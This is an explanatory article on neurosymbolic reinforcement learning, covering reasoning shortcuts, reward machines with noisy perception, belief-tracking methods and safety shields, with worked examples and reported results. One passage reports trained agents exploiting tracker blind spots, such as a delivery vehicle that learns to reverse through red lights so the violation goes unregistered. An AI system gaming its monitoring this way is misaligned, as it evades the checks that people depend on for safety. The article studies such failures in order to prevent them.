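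**Editing the rules** requires no new labels. For example, an engineer could add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights would then report both colours and break the rule. This works only if the data includes such scenes, and a flexible network could still satisfy the rule by reporting no green light whenever a pedestrian is present. Some rules also can't be edited, because they are fixed by the task, as in addition. The 2026 review lists both extra tasks and edited rules as untested on BDD-OIA.

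**Ensembles** can help detect shortcuts, but they don't remove them. A single network is usually confident in its symbols even when they are wrong. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and rewards them for finding different symbols that all fit the labels. One network might label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. When the system averages their outputs, it becomes uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but stays confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. Engineers can then focus their labelling on the uncertain symbols.

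Training one network to give uncertain predictions can make the car less safe, although it costs less than using the ensemble. Suppose a pedestrian is present and the network assigns "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. Most of these systems treat the symbols as independent, so they calculate a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that neither is present, in which case the rule outputs "go". The ensemble avoids this because each member outputs one symbol or the other, and either one leads to "stop".

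### Information hidden in soft values

Concept leakage is a different problem, in which a symbol carries information that its name doesn't convey. Perception networks usually output a number between 0 and 1 for each symbol. Suppose the delivery vehicle's network outputs 0.99 for "pedestrian" when someone is walking towards the road and 0.90 when someone is walking away. A learned action selector could use this difference to brake only for the first person. The symbol is correct both times, but a person who reads "pedestrian: yes" in the log can't see why the vehicle behaved differently.

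Rounding every value to 0 or 1 prevents this leakage, and so does a written rule that only tests whether the value is above 0.5. Neither helps with a shortcut, because swapped symbols are still swapped after rounding. Engineers can test for leakage by rounding the values and checking whether the policy gets worse. The test isn't conclusive, because soft values also represent real uncertainty, and losing that information may make the policy worse even without leakage.

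Soft values can also let a network satisfy a rule without learning what the rule was meant to teach. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe a network that has no labelled examples of the digit 6, only the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for any upside-down image, and so never learn what a 6 looks like. Their remedy ties each network output to exactly one logical statement, so that when a rule is broken, the output responsible is corrected directly. On variants of the digit tasks, the remedy significantly reduced both this problem and ordinary shortcuts.

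### When the rules are learned too

A system that learns its rules as well as its symbols, instead of being given correct rules, has more ways to be right for the wrong reasons. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. The system could learn to represent odd digits by 1 and even digits by 0, and then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which are all correct. But for an even digit followed by an odd one, which training didn't include, it gives −1 instead of 1.

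Researchers call these cases joint reasoning shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues report that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Symbol labels are also less effective against them. In the example, checking against such labels would show that the system recognises odd and even digits perfectly, but its rule would still be wrong. A hand-written rule therefore makes the system readable and also limits what the symbols can come to mean.

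### Policies trained by reward

A reward usually provides less information about what the symbols mean than a label does, because it may arrive late and depend on many steps. In the delivery vehicle's state machine, the penalty for running a red light comes only when the vehicle gets home. If a network with a memory learned "ran-red-light" from the reward alone, it could switch the symbol on at any point between the junction and home and still predict every reward correctly.

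Research on this question is at an early stage. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2024 system, neural reward machines, that learns to recognise objects in a small grid world from a written state machine and its rewards. In one task, the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door, and must avoid lava. The network can therefore swap the labels "pickaxe" and "gem" without losing any reward. The researchers counted shortcuts like this one for the kinds of task common in this field and found extremely large numbers of them. The shortcuts didn't slow learning on a single task, because they only renamed objects, but they could cause problems when the agent reused its symbols for another task.

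*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) studied spatial symbols in Atari games. Its policy contains written rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder", and a small network learns from play what "left of a ladder" means. The network receives the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

The researchers warn that reward alone could lead the network to swap "left" and "right". With the ladder rule, a complete swap would presumably be noticed because the player would walk away from the ladder, but smaller errors could easily go unnoticed.

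GRAIL therefore asks a language model to write a short program for the ordinary meaning of each symbol. During training, it compares the network's output with the program's output at 49 × 49 points and adds the mismatch to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = policy loss + (1 − γ*t*/*T*) × *c* × mismatch

Here *c* sets the strength of the guidance, *t* is the current training step and *T* is the last one. If γ is 1, the guidance falls to zero by the end of training.

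In the first stage of training, the researchers removed the enemies and gave rewards only for the main goals. These are the average scores in two of the games, each from three training runs:

| Source of the spatial symbols | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model's program (GPT-4o / Claude) | 1,112 / 910 | 783 / 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
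| GRAIL (guided by GPT-4o / Claude) | 3,540 / 3,625 | 874 / 981 |

In Kangaroo, training needed both reward and the language model. The language model didn't know that "left of a ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same floor as the ladder, and the network learned this from play. The agent reached more goals as its symbols moved further from the language model's version. In Seaquest, reward alone did about as well as GRAIL, so the score there is weak evidence that the symbols are right.

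Shindo and colleagues then looked at what the symbols responded to. Some Kangaroo agents with reasonable scores had learned a "left of ladder" symbol that switched on for a ladder on a different floor. Their "on ladder" symbol was more active on the top floor even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earned so much reward. These errors were most common when the guidance was weak. The researchers could find them because each symbol depends on just two numbers and can be drawn as a map of the screen, which isn't possible for a symbol that depends on a whole camera image. The object positions came from the game's memory, so GRAIL hasn't yet been tested on the harder problem of learning what the objects are.

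### When a shortcut does no harm

Marconato and colleagues don't think shortcuts make neurosymbolic systems unusable. A system with a shortcut can be just as accurate on its training task as one without. If it applies its rules when it runs, its output also always complies with them, given the symbols it reports. Some distinctions also don't matter, such as the difference between a barrier and a fallen tree for a car that must stop for every obstacle.

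This is a good reply for a system that does one job under fixed rules, in situations like those in its training data, and whose symbols nobody uses for anything else. A sorting machine that only has to accept or reject parts might qualify. A driverless car probably wouldn't, because its developers will want to change its rules, read its logs after an accident and prove things about how it treats pedestrians. For each purpose, they would first need to check the relevant symbols against labelled images, including images of situations that the old rules didn't require the car to distinguish.

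## What happens when perception errs and the state tracker remembers the error?

A policy that uses only the current image recovers from a misreading as soon as its network reads the next image correctly. A policy with a state machine may not recover, because the misreading can move the machine into a wrong state, where it stays even after the network reads images correctly again.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's network mistakes a cardboard box for the package and outputs "package-collected". The machine moves from "empty" to "loaded", so the policy drives the vehicle home without the package. Later correct readings can't correct the mistake, because the machine has no transition from "loaded" back to "empty". Missing the real package does less harm, because the machine stays in "empty" and the vehicle can return to the same spot and try again.

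Rare errors become likely over a long trip. If the network wrongly outputs "package-collected" in 1% of steps, independently of other steps, the chance of at least one false reading in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A policy without memory would act on a false reading in about one of those steps on average, but a single false reading could leave the policy with the machine in a wrong state for much of the trip.

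A designer can limit the damage from a perception error when the tracked fact is about the present. A weight sensor in the load bay could report at every step whether the package is there, and a new rule could return the state tracker to "empty" when it isn't. No sensor can recheck "ran red" in this way, because it is a fact about the past.

### Adding noise to a perfect machine

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage from perception errors in two small worlds. Each has three rooms and a hallway, and the agent can see only the room it is in. In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent must find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, the first room shows a symbol and sometimes an arrow, which determine what the agent must collect and where.

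The researchers wrote a correct reward machine for each world and trained ten agents per world with perfect labels. They then tested each agent in 1,000 episodes at each noise level. They added noise by removing one of the true propositions from a reading or replacing it with a random one.

| Share of readings altered | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
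| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

In CookieWorld, the agents failed by running out of time after 500 steps in a task that normally takes 36. In SymbolWorld, they failed by collecting the wrong symbol. If the noise makes the agent misread a club as a spade when it first reads the instructions, the machine moves to the state for collecting the spade, and the agent pursues the wrong goal even if every later reading is correct.

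Random noise rarely corrupts that one reading, which partly explains SymbolWorld's high scores. An attacker who could choose when to interfere would need to alter only that reading, so these scores are little evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks.

### Three ways to track the state

A tracker can do better than treat every reading as true. Li and colleagues compared three methods.

The **naive** method takes the network's likeliest reading, σ̂ₜ, and looks up the next state in the hand-written machine:

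ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, σ̂ₜ)

The result is a single state, with no record of how doubtful the reading was.

**Independent belief updating** keeps a probability for every state. If *Pₜ*(σ) is the probability that the network gives to the set of propositions σ, the new belief is

ũₜ(*u*) = Σ ũₜ₋₁(*u′*) · *Pₜ*(σ)

where the sum runs over every pair of *u′* and σ for which δᵤ(*u′*, σ) = *u*. For example, if the belief in "loaded" is 0.2 and the network gives "package-collected" a probability of 0.3, the new belief in "loaded" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

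**Temporal dependency modelling** predicts the machine's state directly from the history:

ũₜ = *M*(*hₜ*)

Here *M* is usually a recurrent network, the kind of learned tracker described earlier.

### Digging twice in the same place

In the gold-mining problem, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. Four cells of a small grid contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't tell the two minerals apart, but it has a fixed estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold. The estimates for the two pyrite cells are 0.6 and 0.3.

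The naive method counts any cell with an estimate above 0.5 as gold. The robot typically digs once, at a nearby pyrite cell with an estimate of 0.6, and goes straight to the depot with nothing of value.

Independent updating fails less obviously. If the robot digs once at the cell with the estimate of 0.3, the belief that the robot has gold rises to 0.3, which is reasonable. A second dig there raises the belief to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. After *k* digs it is 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 0.97 for ten digs. But either every dig in that cell produces gold or none does, so the belief should stay at 0.3.

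The formula works for digs in different cells, but for repeated digs in the same cell it counts the same evidence twice. If the robot digs once in each pyrite cell and the two estimates are independent, then by the robot's estimates the probability that it has gold is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72.

In the experiments, robots with independent updating dug repeatedly in the same cells. When the researchers changed the tracker to update only on the first dig in each cell, the robots learned to dig in several cells before going to the depot. This fix requires recognising that two digs are in the same cell. It doesn't extend to camera images, where two slightly different views can produce the same error.

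The robots learned from true rewards, but their policies still came to rely on the tracker's misleading output. Training can in principle correct for a bad tracker, since Li and colleagues prove that the choice of tracker doesn't change the optimal policy, because the policy also receives the history.

### Cleaning a kitchen from the hall

A household robot starts in the foyer and must make sure three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the robot can't check without entering the kitchen. Until then, the best possible estimate for each chore stays at 1/3.

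Independent updating treats each step as a new chance that the chore is done. After *t* steps in the foyer, it puts the probability at 1 − (2/3)^*t*:

| Steps in the foyer | Belief that a given chore is done | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

After five steps, the belief that all three chores are done is 0.87³ ≈ 0.65, but the true probability is 1/27, about 0.04. The robot learned to wander outside the kitchen and never go in.

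The naive method happened to work here. Each chore had a 1/3 chance of being done already. Because that is below 1/2, the method recorded every chore as not done, and the robot went in and did what was needed. If the chance had been 2/3, the method would have recorded the kitchen as clean from the start.

### Why the vehicle learns to reverse

The delivery vehicle's camera faces away from the traffic light when it reverses into the junction. Suppose the light is red 40% of the time. Then the vehicle most likely didn't run a red light, so the naive tracker always stays in the "clean" state.

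If the vehicle drives forwards through a red light, the tracker immediately moves to "ran red", and the policy can learn that this state leads to a lower reward. If it reverses through a red light, it gets the same penalty on arriving home, but the tracker gives no earlier sign of it. Reversing also avoids the wait for green. In these experiments, each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 3%, so a reward that came ten steps sooner was worth about a third more. The naive vehicle often learned to reverse through the junction, including on red.

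Perception is working correctly here. Li and colleagues show that even the best possible estimate of the propositions leads to this behaviour if the tracker keeps only the most likely one.

With independent updating, reversing raises the belief in "ran red" to 0.4. The policy can learn to avoid that, and the vehicle learned to face the junction and wait for green. Independent updating works here because each crossing is a separate event, unlike repeated digs in one cell.

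### Which methods can be right in principle?

Li and colleagues call a tracking method consistent if some ideal perception model would make the method's belief correct for every possible history. All three methods are consistent when the policy can observe the full state, because an ideal model would predict the truth of every proposition with certainty, but only direct prediction is consistent when part of the state is hidden.

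Independent updating can represent a belief of 0.5, which the naive method can't, but it fails when later evidence should lower a belief. Suppose the vehicle has just reversed through the junction, and the belief in "ran red" is 0.4. A step later, the light comes into view and is yellow. Yellow lasts one step and always follows green, so the light was green when the vehicle crossed, and the belief should fall to zero. But the machine has no transition from "ran red" to "clean", so no new reading can lower the belief. A network that predicts the state from the whole history doesn't have this restriction.

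The experiments matched this analysis:

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs at a pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
| Delivery | Reverses through the junction | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Stays outside | Does the chores |

Over eight training runs per method, direct prediction performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels in every task. Direct prediction also produced the most accurate beliefs on 100 test trips driven at random. In the delivery and kitchen tasks, the researchers kept training the perception networks while the policies learned, so the networks had almost unlimited data from the right situations. The naive and independent methods still failed, so better perception training would not have fixed them.

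In a fourth task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. All three methods produced good policies, although only direct prediction tracked the state accurately on random trips. The perception networks were uncertain mainly about whether the car was close enough to count as touching a pillar. The trained cars drove closer, which shows that a policy can sometimes avoid the situations that make its tracker unreliable.

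Direct prediction needs training histories labelled with the true states of one particular machine. If the designer adds a second package to the task, the tracker needs new labels and new training, while the other two methods can keep the same perception network and use the edited machine. Some transitions may also be too rare to learn, such as running a red light in recordings of careful drivers. People can read the learned tracker's output, a probability for each named state, but they can't see how the tracker computed it.

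### Learning the machine from noisy labels

All of these methods start with a correct machine. Prob-IRM, the method in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, learns the machine as well, using labels that may be wrong. It assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode succeeded, failed or ended unfinished.

It works as follows:

1. The agent acts and records a probability for each proposition at each step.
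2. The algorithm turns each record into several definite histories by drawing each proposition at random with its recorded probability. A proposition with probability 0.9 appears in about nine out of ten.
3. A program called ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples, looks for the machine with the lowest score, where score = length of the rules + penalties for the examples they don't explain. Histories that come up often carry larger penalties.
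4. The agent trains with this machine, using independent belief updating. If the machine predicts the outcomes of episodes badly, the algorithm learns a new one and training of the policy starts again.

Step 3 lets the method ignore misreadings, but it can also make the method ignore real events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the work, gives an example in which reaching either A or B completes the task. If adding a rule for B carries a penalty of 6 and leaving B's example unexplained carries a penalty of 5, the best-scoring machine omits B. To reduce this risk, the extended method gives more weight to rare kinds of outcome and adds examples generated from the previous machine. A learned machine for the delivery vehicle could still omit "ran red" for the same reason if violations were rare enough.

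The method can also omit steps that the training world makes unavoidable. If the only route to the office passes the coffee machine, the state machine learned for "get coffee, then go to the office" may check only for reaching the office. If someone then opens another route, it will accept trips without coffee.

The 2024 experiments used an office grid where an agent had to visit places in order. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first step were noisy, and their detections were right 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. Prob-IRM mostly matched agents with a hand-written machine, except on the noisiest version of a coffee-and-mail task and the two noisiest versions of a task with four places to visit. When all the sensors were noisy, training at 50% accuracy didn't finish within 24 hours, and the lowest practical accuracy was about 75%.

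The 2026 version uses neural networks for the policy and adds a world of moving coloured balls that the agent must touch in order. When detections were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, it again did about as well as the hand-written machine, except for a drop on the four-place task at 80%. An earlier learning method that treats every label as correct did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it.

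At 80% accuracy, the agents did well with up to three places to visit, worse with four and much worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free histories become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If each of five necessary detections is right 80% of the time, all five are right only 33% of the time.

In one test, the learned machine beat the hand-written one. The task was to get coffee and take it to the office, and all the relevant sensors were noisy. The hand-written machine could go straight to "task complete" if coffee and office appeared in the same reading. That is correct with perfect labels, but with noisy ones the probability of "task complete" grew a little at every step, until the episode ended too early. This probability grew more slowly in the learned machine. A state machine that describes the task correctly is therefore not always the best one to use with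 unreliable perception.

The researchers also replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, whose average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Neither machine led to the best possible performance, and the learned one was slightly worse than the hand-written one.

### When is a second look new evidence?

Prob-IRM inherits the problem of repeated evidence. In an example from Parac and colleagues, two of the office's 108 cells contain a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. Coffee is so rare that a detection is still fairly weak evidence:

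P(coffee | detection) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

If the agent stays in the same cell and the sensor keeps detecting coffee, independent updating raises the belief to 0.88 and then 0.96.

The correct probability depends on why the sensor makes mistakes. If it detects a cup every time it sees a poster of one, the second detection adds no information and the probability stays at 0.65. If the errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives 0.995 after two detections. Independent updating's 0.88 is wrong in both cases. Parac and colleagues report that the problem had little practical effect in their experiments, but their main tests used simulated sensors with fixed error rates, which are much simpler than a camera.

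### Labels from a vision-language model

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose vision-language model, Gemma-4-31B, to label the images. The same model can also write the machine from a plain-language description of the task. The generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. The researchers trained the policies with expert-written machines so that they could test the labels separately.

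Their tracker takes the labeller's error rates into account:

ũₜ(*u′*) ∝ Σ ũₜ₋₁(*u*) · P(σ | *u*) · P(σ̂ₜ | σ)

The sum runs over every pair of a state *u* and a set of true propositions σ that leads to *u′*, and ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. P(σ | *u*) is how likely σ is in state *u*, and P(σ̂ₜ | σ) is how likely the model is to output σ̂ₜ when σ is true. The researchers estimated these error rates from trips with correct labels.

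Suppose the delivery vehicle is empty and has a 1% chance of collecting the package at each step. The labeller detects 90% of real collections and gives a false alarm in 5% of other steps. After one detection, "loaded" has a weight of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 and "empty" has a weight of 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, so the belief in "loaded" is 0.009/0.0585 ≈ 0.15. The naive method would set it to 1. Because the weights are scaled to sum to 1, later readings can also lower the belief, which independent updating doesn't allow.

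The experiments covered 12 tasks in a grid world, a simulated robot arm's workspace and a 3D world. In the grid and 3D worlds, the labels were accurate and all the trackers did about equally well. The differences appeared with the robot arm, where the images were harder to label. These are average success rates over five training runs:

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | With error rates | Perfect labels |
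|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put a cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put a cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Keeping a belief did not help by itself, since independent updating did no better than the naive method. The gain came from using information about how often the labeller was wrong and which combinations of facts were possible. Even that wasn't enough for the closing task, the only one that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window, which it did least reliably. The formula also treats the labeller's errors at different steps as independent, so if a camera angle always causes the same error, each repetition would still count as new evidence.

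In the grid world, the researchers also flipped 2% of the labels at random. On a task that required visiting six objects in a fixed order of colours, the success rate of naive tracking fell from 0.99 to 0.55, while that of the tracker with error rates fell from 0.98 to 0.79. On a task that required avoiding certain objects, naive tracking fell from 0.95 to 0.70, and the tracker with error rates fell to 0.85.

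### Would a network without a tracker do better?

A recurrent network has no hand-written transitions that could keep it in a wrong state, and it could in principle learn which readings are unreliable. It still did worse in most of these experiments. It made little progress in Li and colleagues' tasks. The comparison in the 2026 Prob-IRM experiments is fairer, because the recurrent network received the same noisy labels as Prob-IRM and neither method started with a reward machine. The recurrent network never reliably completed the office tasks, even without noise.

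The recurrent network failed even without noise, which suggests that the difficulty is learning what to remember when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. A state machine divides the task into steps, and Prob-IRM also gives the agent extra reward for progress through them. The recurrent network had neither the steps nor the extra reward, and its memory was small, at 32 units. Li and colleagues' best tracker was also a recurrent network, but it was trained on labelled states instead of rewards. The results are therefore stronger evidence for specifying what a network should remember than for writing transitions by hand.

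On a task with three coloured balls, however, the recurrent network learned slowly but eventually succeeded, while the method that learned a machine and trusted every label did badly once the labels were noisy. An explicit tracker that ignores perception errors can therefore be worse than none. The tracker is most useful when the task has several steps and the labels are accurate or have a measured error rate. It is most dangerous when the policy can stay in a situation that perception can't resolve, as the robot did outside the kitchen.

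## Can hand-written safety rules protect a system that relies on fallible perception?

When the tracker is in a wrong state, the action selector can run a red light while following its rules exactly. The shield, the policy's last component, is meant to catch such mistakes. It checks each proposed action against a safety rule, and blocks the action or makes it less likely if it is unsafe under that rule. A person can write the rule in one line, but applying it still requires detecting whether the light is red.

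### A shield with access to the true state

To build a classical shield, an engineer supplies a model of how actions change the world and a list of unsafe states. For each state *s* and action *a*, a program works out σ(*s*, *a*), the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next *n* steps if the agent takes *a* now and the safest possible actions afterwards. The shield then applies a limit λ:

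allowed actions in *s* = all *a* for which σ(*s*, *a*) ≤ λ

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the probability that an agent using this approach reaches an unsafe state within *n′* steps. The bound is 1 − (1 − λ)^*n′*, and it holds if the agent always perceives its state correctly, starts in a safe state and always has at least one allowed action. Over 30 steps, the bound is about 3% if λ is 0.001, but about 96% if λ is 0.1.

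Some earlier shields compare each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed limit. The agent then always has an allowed action, but the shield can't guarantee overall safety, because the safest available action may still be dangerous.

### A neural network with a verified fallback

A neural network that is still learning may propose anything, and proving that it is safe after every update would take too long. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, avoid this problem with a system called REVEL. Its policy has three parts:

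- *g* is a simple fallback controller.
- φ, the invariant, is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state. As long as *g* is in control, the agent can't leave φ, even in the worst case.
- *f* is a neural network that normally chooses the action.

At each step, REVEL uses *f*'s action if every state it could lead to lies in φ, and *g*'s action otherwise.

Suppose the delivery vehicle is approaching a red light and its brakes slow it by at least 4 m/s², so at speed *v* it can stop within *v*²/8 metres. The fallback is to brake, and φ contains the states in which the vehicle is at least that far from the stop line. The vehicle is 20 metres from the line and moving at 10 m/s when *f* proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After half a second of this, it would have 14.75 metres left and need 15.1 to stop, so REVEL brakes. If *f* had proposed to hold the speed steady, the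 vehicle would have had 15 metres left and needed only 12.5, so REVEL would have allowed it.

The proof of safety goes step by step. The vehicle starts in φ. If *f* acts, the check has already established that the next state is in φ. If *g* acts, the next state is also in φ because *g* never leaves it. The vehicle therefore always stays in φ, which contains no unsafe states. The proof does not depend on how *f* works, so training can change *f* in any way without breaking the guarantee.

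An overly cautious fallback would still limit the network. REVEL therefore regularly fits a new fallback *g* to imitate the improved policy, and accepts it only with a safety proof and a new φ. To keep the proofs manageable, *g* consists of a few linear formulas, each for a different region of states. A person writes the first *g*, and REVEL learns the later ones.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks. Two comparison methods without worst-case guarantees each broke the safety rules during training in eight of the ten. One of them averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum task, even though it was designed for safe learning. On seven tasks, REVEL performed about as well as the other comparison method or better. On four, it also beat a version of itself that never updated *g*. Computing new fallbacks and their proofs took an average of 87% of REVEL's training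 time on eight of the tasks.

REVEL's safety guarantee assumes that the system has the true state and that a hand-built model covers every way the environment might behave. If the camera system mistakes a red light for green, the stop line no longer counts as a limit, and REVEL lets the vehicle drive on.

### Making risky actions less likely

A light that is probably green doesn't fit a shield that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use probabilities instead. A neural network estimates how likely each relevant fact is, and a short hand-written logic program turns these estimates into P(safe | *s*, *a*), the probability that an action is safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1:

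π⁺(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) P(safe | *s*, *a*) / Σ π(*a′* | *s*) P(safe | *s*, *a′*)

At the junction, suppose the policy gives "go" a probability of 0.8 and "stop" 0.2. Stopping is always safe, and going is unsafe only on red. If the network gives red a probability of 30%, multiplying each action's probability by its probability of being safe gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for "go" and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for "stop". Dividing by their sum makes the new probability of "go" 0.56/0.76 ≈ 0.74.

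| Estimated probability of red | Probability of "go" after shielding |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.74 |
| 60% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0 |

If the light is red but the network puts the probability of red at 1%, the shield changes almost nothing. Even at 90%, protection is limited, because a vehicle that chose its action independently at each step would have an 81% chance of driving off within five steps.

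Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original, but only according to the shield's own estimates. In the 30% case, the estimated probability of a safe action rises only from 0.76 to 0.78. Much of the protection therefore has to come from training, which adjusts the policy with the shield in place and adds a penalty of −log P(safe) for risky proposals.

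The researchers tested the method in two versions each of three games. They compared it with an unshielded agent and with a hard shield, which rounds each sensor reading to yes or no and rejects unsafe actions. The sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. The table gives safety violations during training, on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs between games:

| Game | No shield | Hard shield | Probabilistic shield |
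|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid fires, reliable steps | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Avoid fires, unreliable steps | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Avoid one moving ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Avoid two moving ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Keep a car off the grass, smooth track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Keep a car off the grass, winding track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield usually did best, but the gap between the two shields was about as large with perfect sensors, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of poor perception. The difference seems to come mainly from training. The hard shield's learner updates its policy as if it had chosen every action itself, without accounting for the rejected ones. Removing the penalty also raised the probabilistic shield's violations in the first game from 0.01 to 0.29.

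On the smooth track, the hard shield was worse than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The written rule uses the location of the grass but not the car's speed, so it can allow an action that carries the car onto the grass. This failure comes from which facts the rule uses, so perceiving those same facts more accurately wouldn't prevent it.

### Looking further ahead

Accelerating towards a green light may be safe now but leave too little room to stop when the light changes. A logic program can check several future steps, but the computation needed rises steeply. In the one-ghost game, checking two steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.65, and checking three reduced them to 0.57. At four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds.

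*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation. Its agent chooses between options, longer pieces of behaviour such as "drive to the next junction on the left". The safety of an option is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. For example, an option with five steps, each 98% safe, is 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% safe. The shield then reweights options as the previous method reweights actions.

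Calculating this in advance would require a model of the world, so a second neural network, the safety critic, learns it from experience. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate for the option towards

*y* = P(safe | *s*, *a*) × [β + (1 − β) × estimate for the rest of the option]

where β is the probability that the option ends at the next state. If the current step is 99% safe, the option is certain to continue and the critic rates the rest at 0.90, the target is 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89.

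The tests used a simulated city where schoolchildren blocked the shortest route in half of the episodes. On the larger map, an agent with a critic trained beforehand had almost no violations. An agent that trained its critic along the way had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options.

Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so these results don't cover perception errors. The method also makes part of the shield harder to inspect, because a person can read the rule for a single step but a neural network judges the whole trip to the next junction.

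### Shielding every state the camera might be showing

The conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues accounts for perception errors by having its perception network return a set of possible states instead of one. Engineers use a technique called conformal prediction to decide how many states to include. They run the network on labelled images that weren't used to train it, then choose a cut-off at which the set contains the true state for, say, 95% of the images.

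The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the set at the junction contains both "green" and "red", the vehicle has to stop. Sometimes no action passes, for example when one possible state requires the vehicle to steer left and another requires it to steer right.

The 95% target is an average over images, so if low sun appears in 5% of them, the network could miss the true state in every one of those and still meet the target. The figure also holds only for images from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and a shielded vehicle ends up in different places from an unshielded one. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeatedly collecting new images with the shield running, but leave this to future work. They proved their bound on the overall risk only for perfect perception.

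The case study used a simulated wheeled robot, in place of an aircraft, to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A network estimated the robot's position (one of five) and heading (one of three) from each camera image. The comparison system applied an ordinary shield to the network's single best estimate. The conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway. With 95% coverage, the robot also completed more runs than the comparison system. It completed fewer at 99% and 99.5%, because the sets of possible states grew and the robot got stuck more often.

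### Allowing for uncertainty about the error rates

A conformal shield treats each image separately. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, also use the history of readings and actions. Their shield works in three stages:

1. Engineers count how often the network gives each reading in each true state, and calculate a range for each error rate. If it reports "green" for 2 of 100 red lights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.
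2. As the system runs, the shield keeps track of all the beliefs that fit the readings so far and some set of error rates within these ranges.
3. The shield allows an action only if, under every one of these beliefs, the action has at least a probability β of being one that a perfect-information shield would allow.

The paper's worked example fits the junction. Suppose the belief in green is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports "green" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the light is green, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is red. After one report of "green", the lowest possible belief in green is

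(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. With β at 0.5, the vehicle may go. With β at 0.6, it has to wait, even though most of the range is above 0.6.

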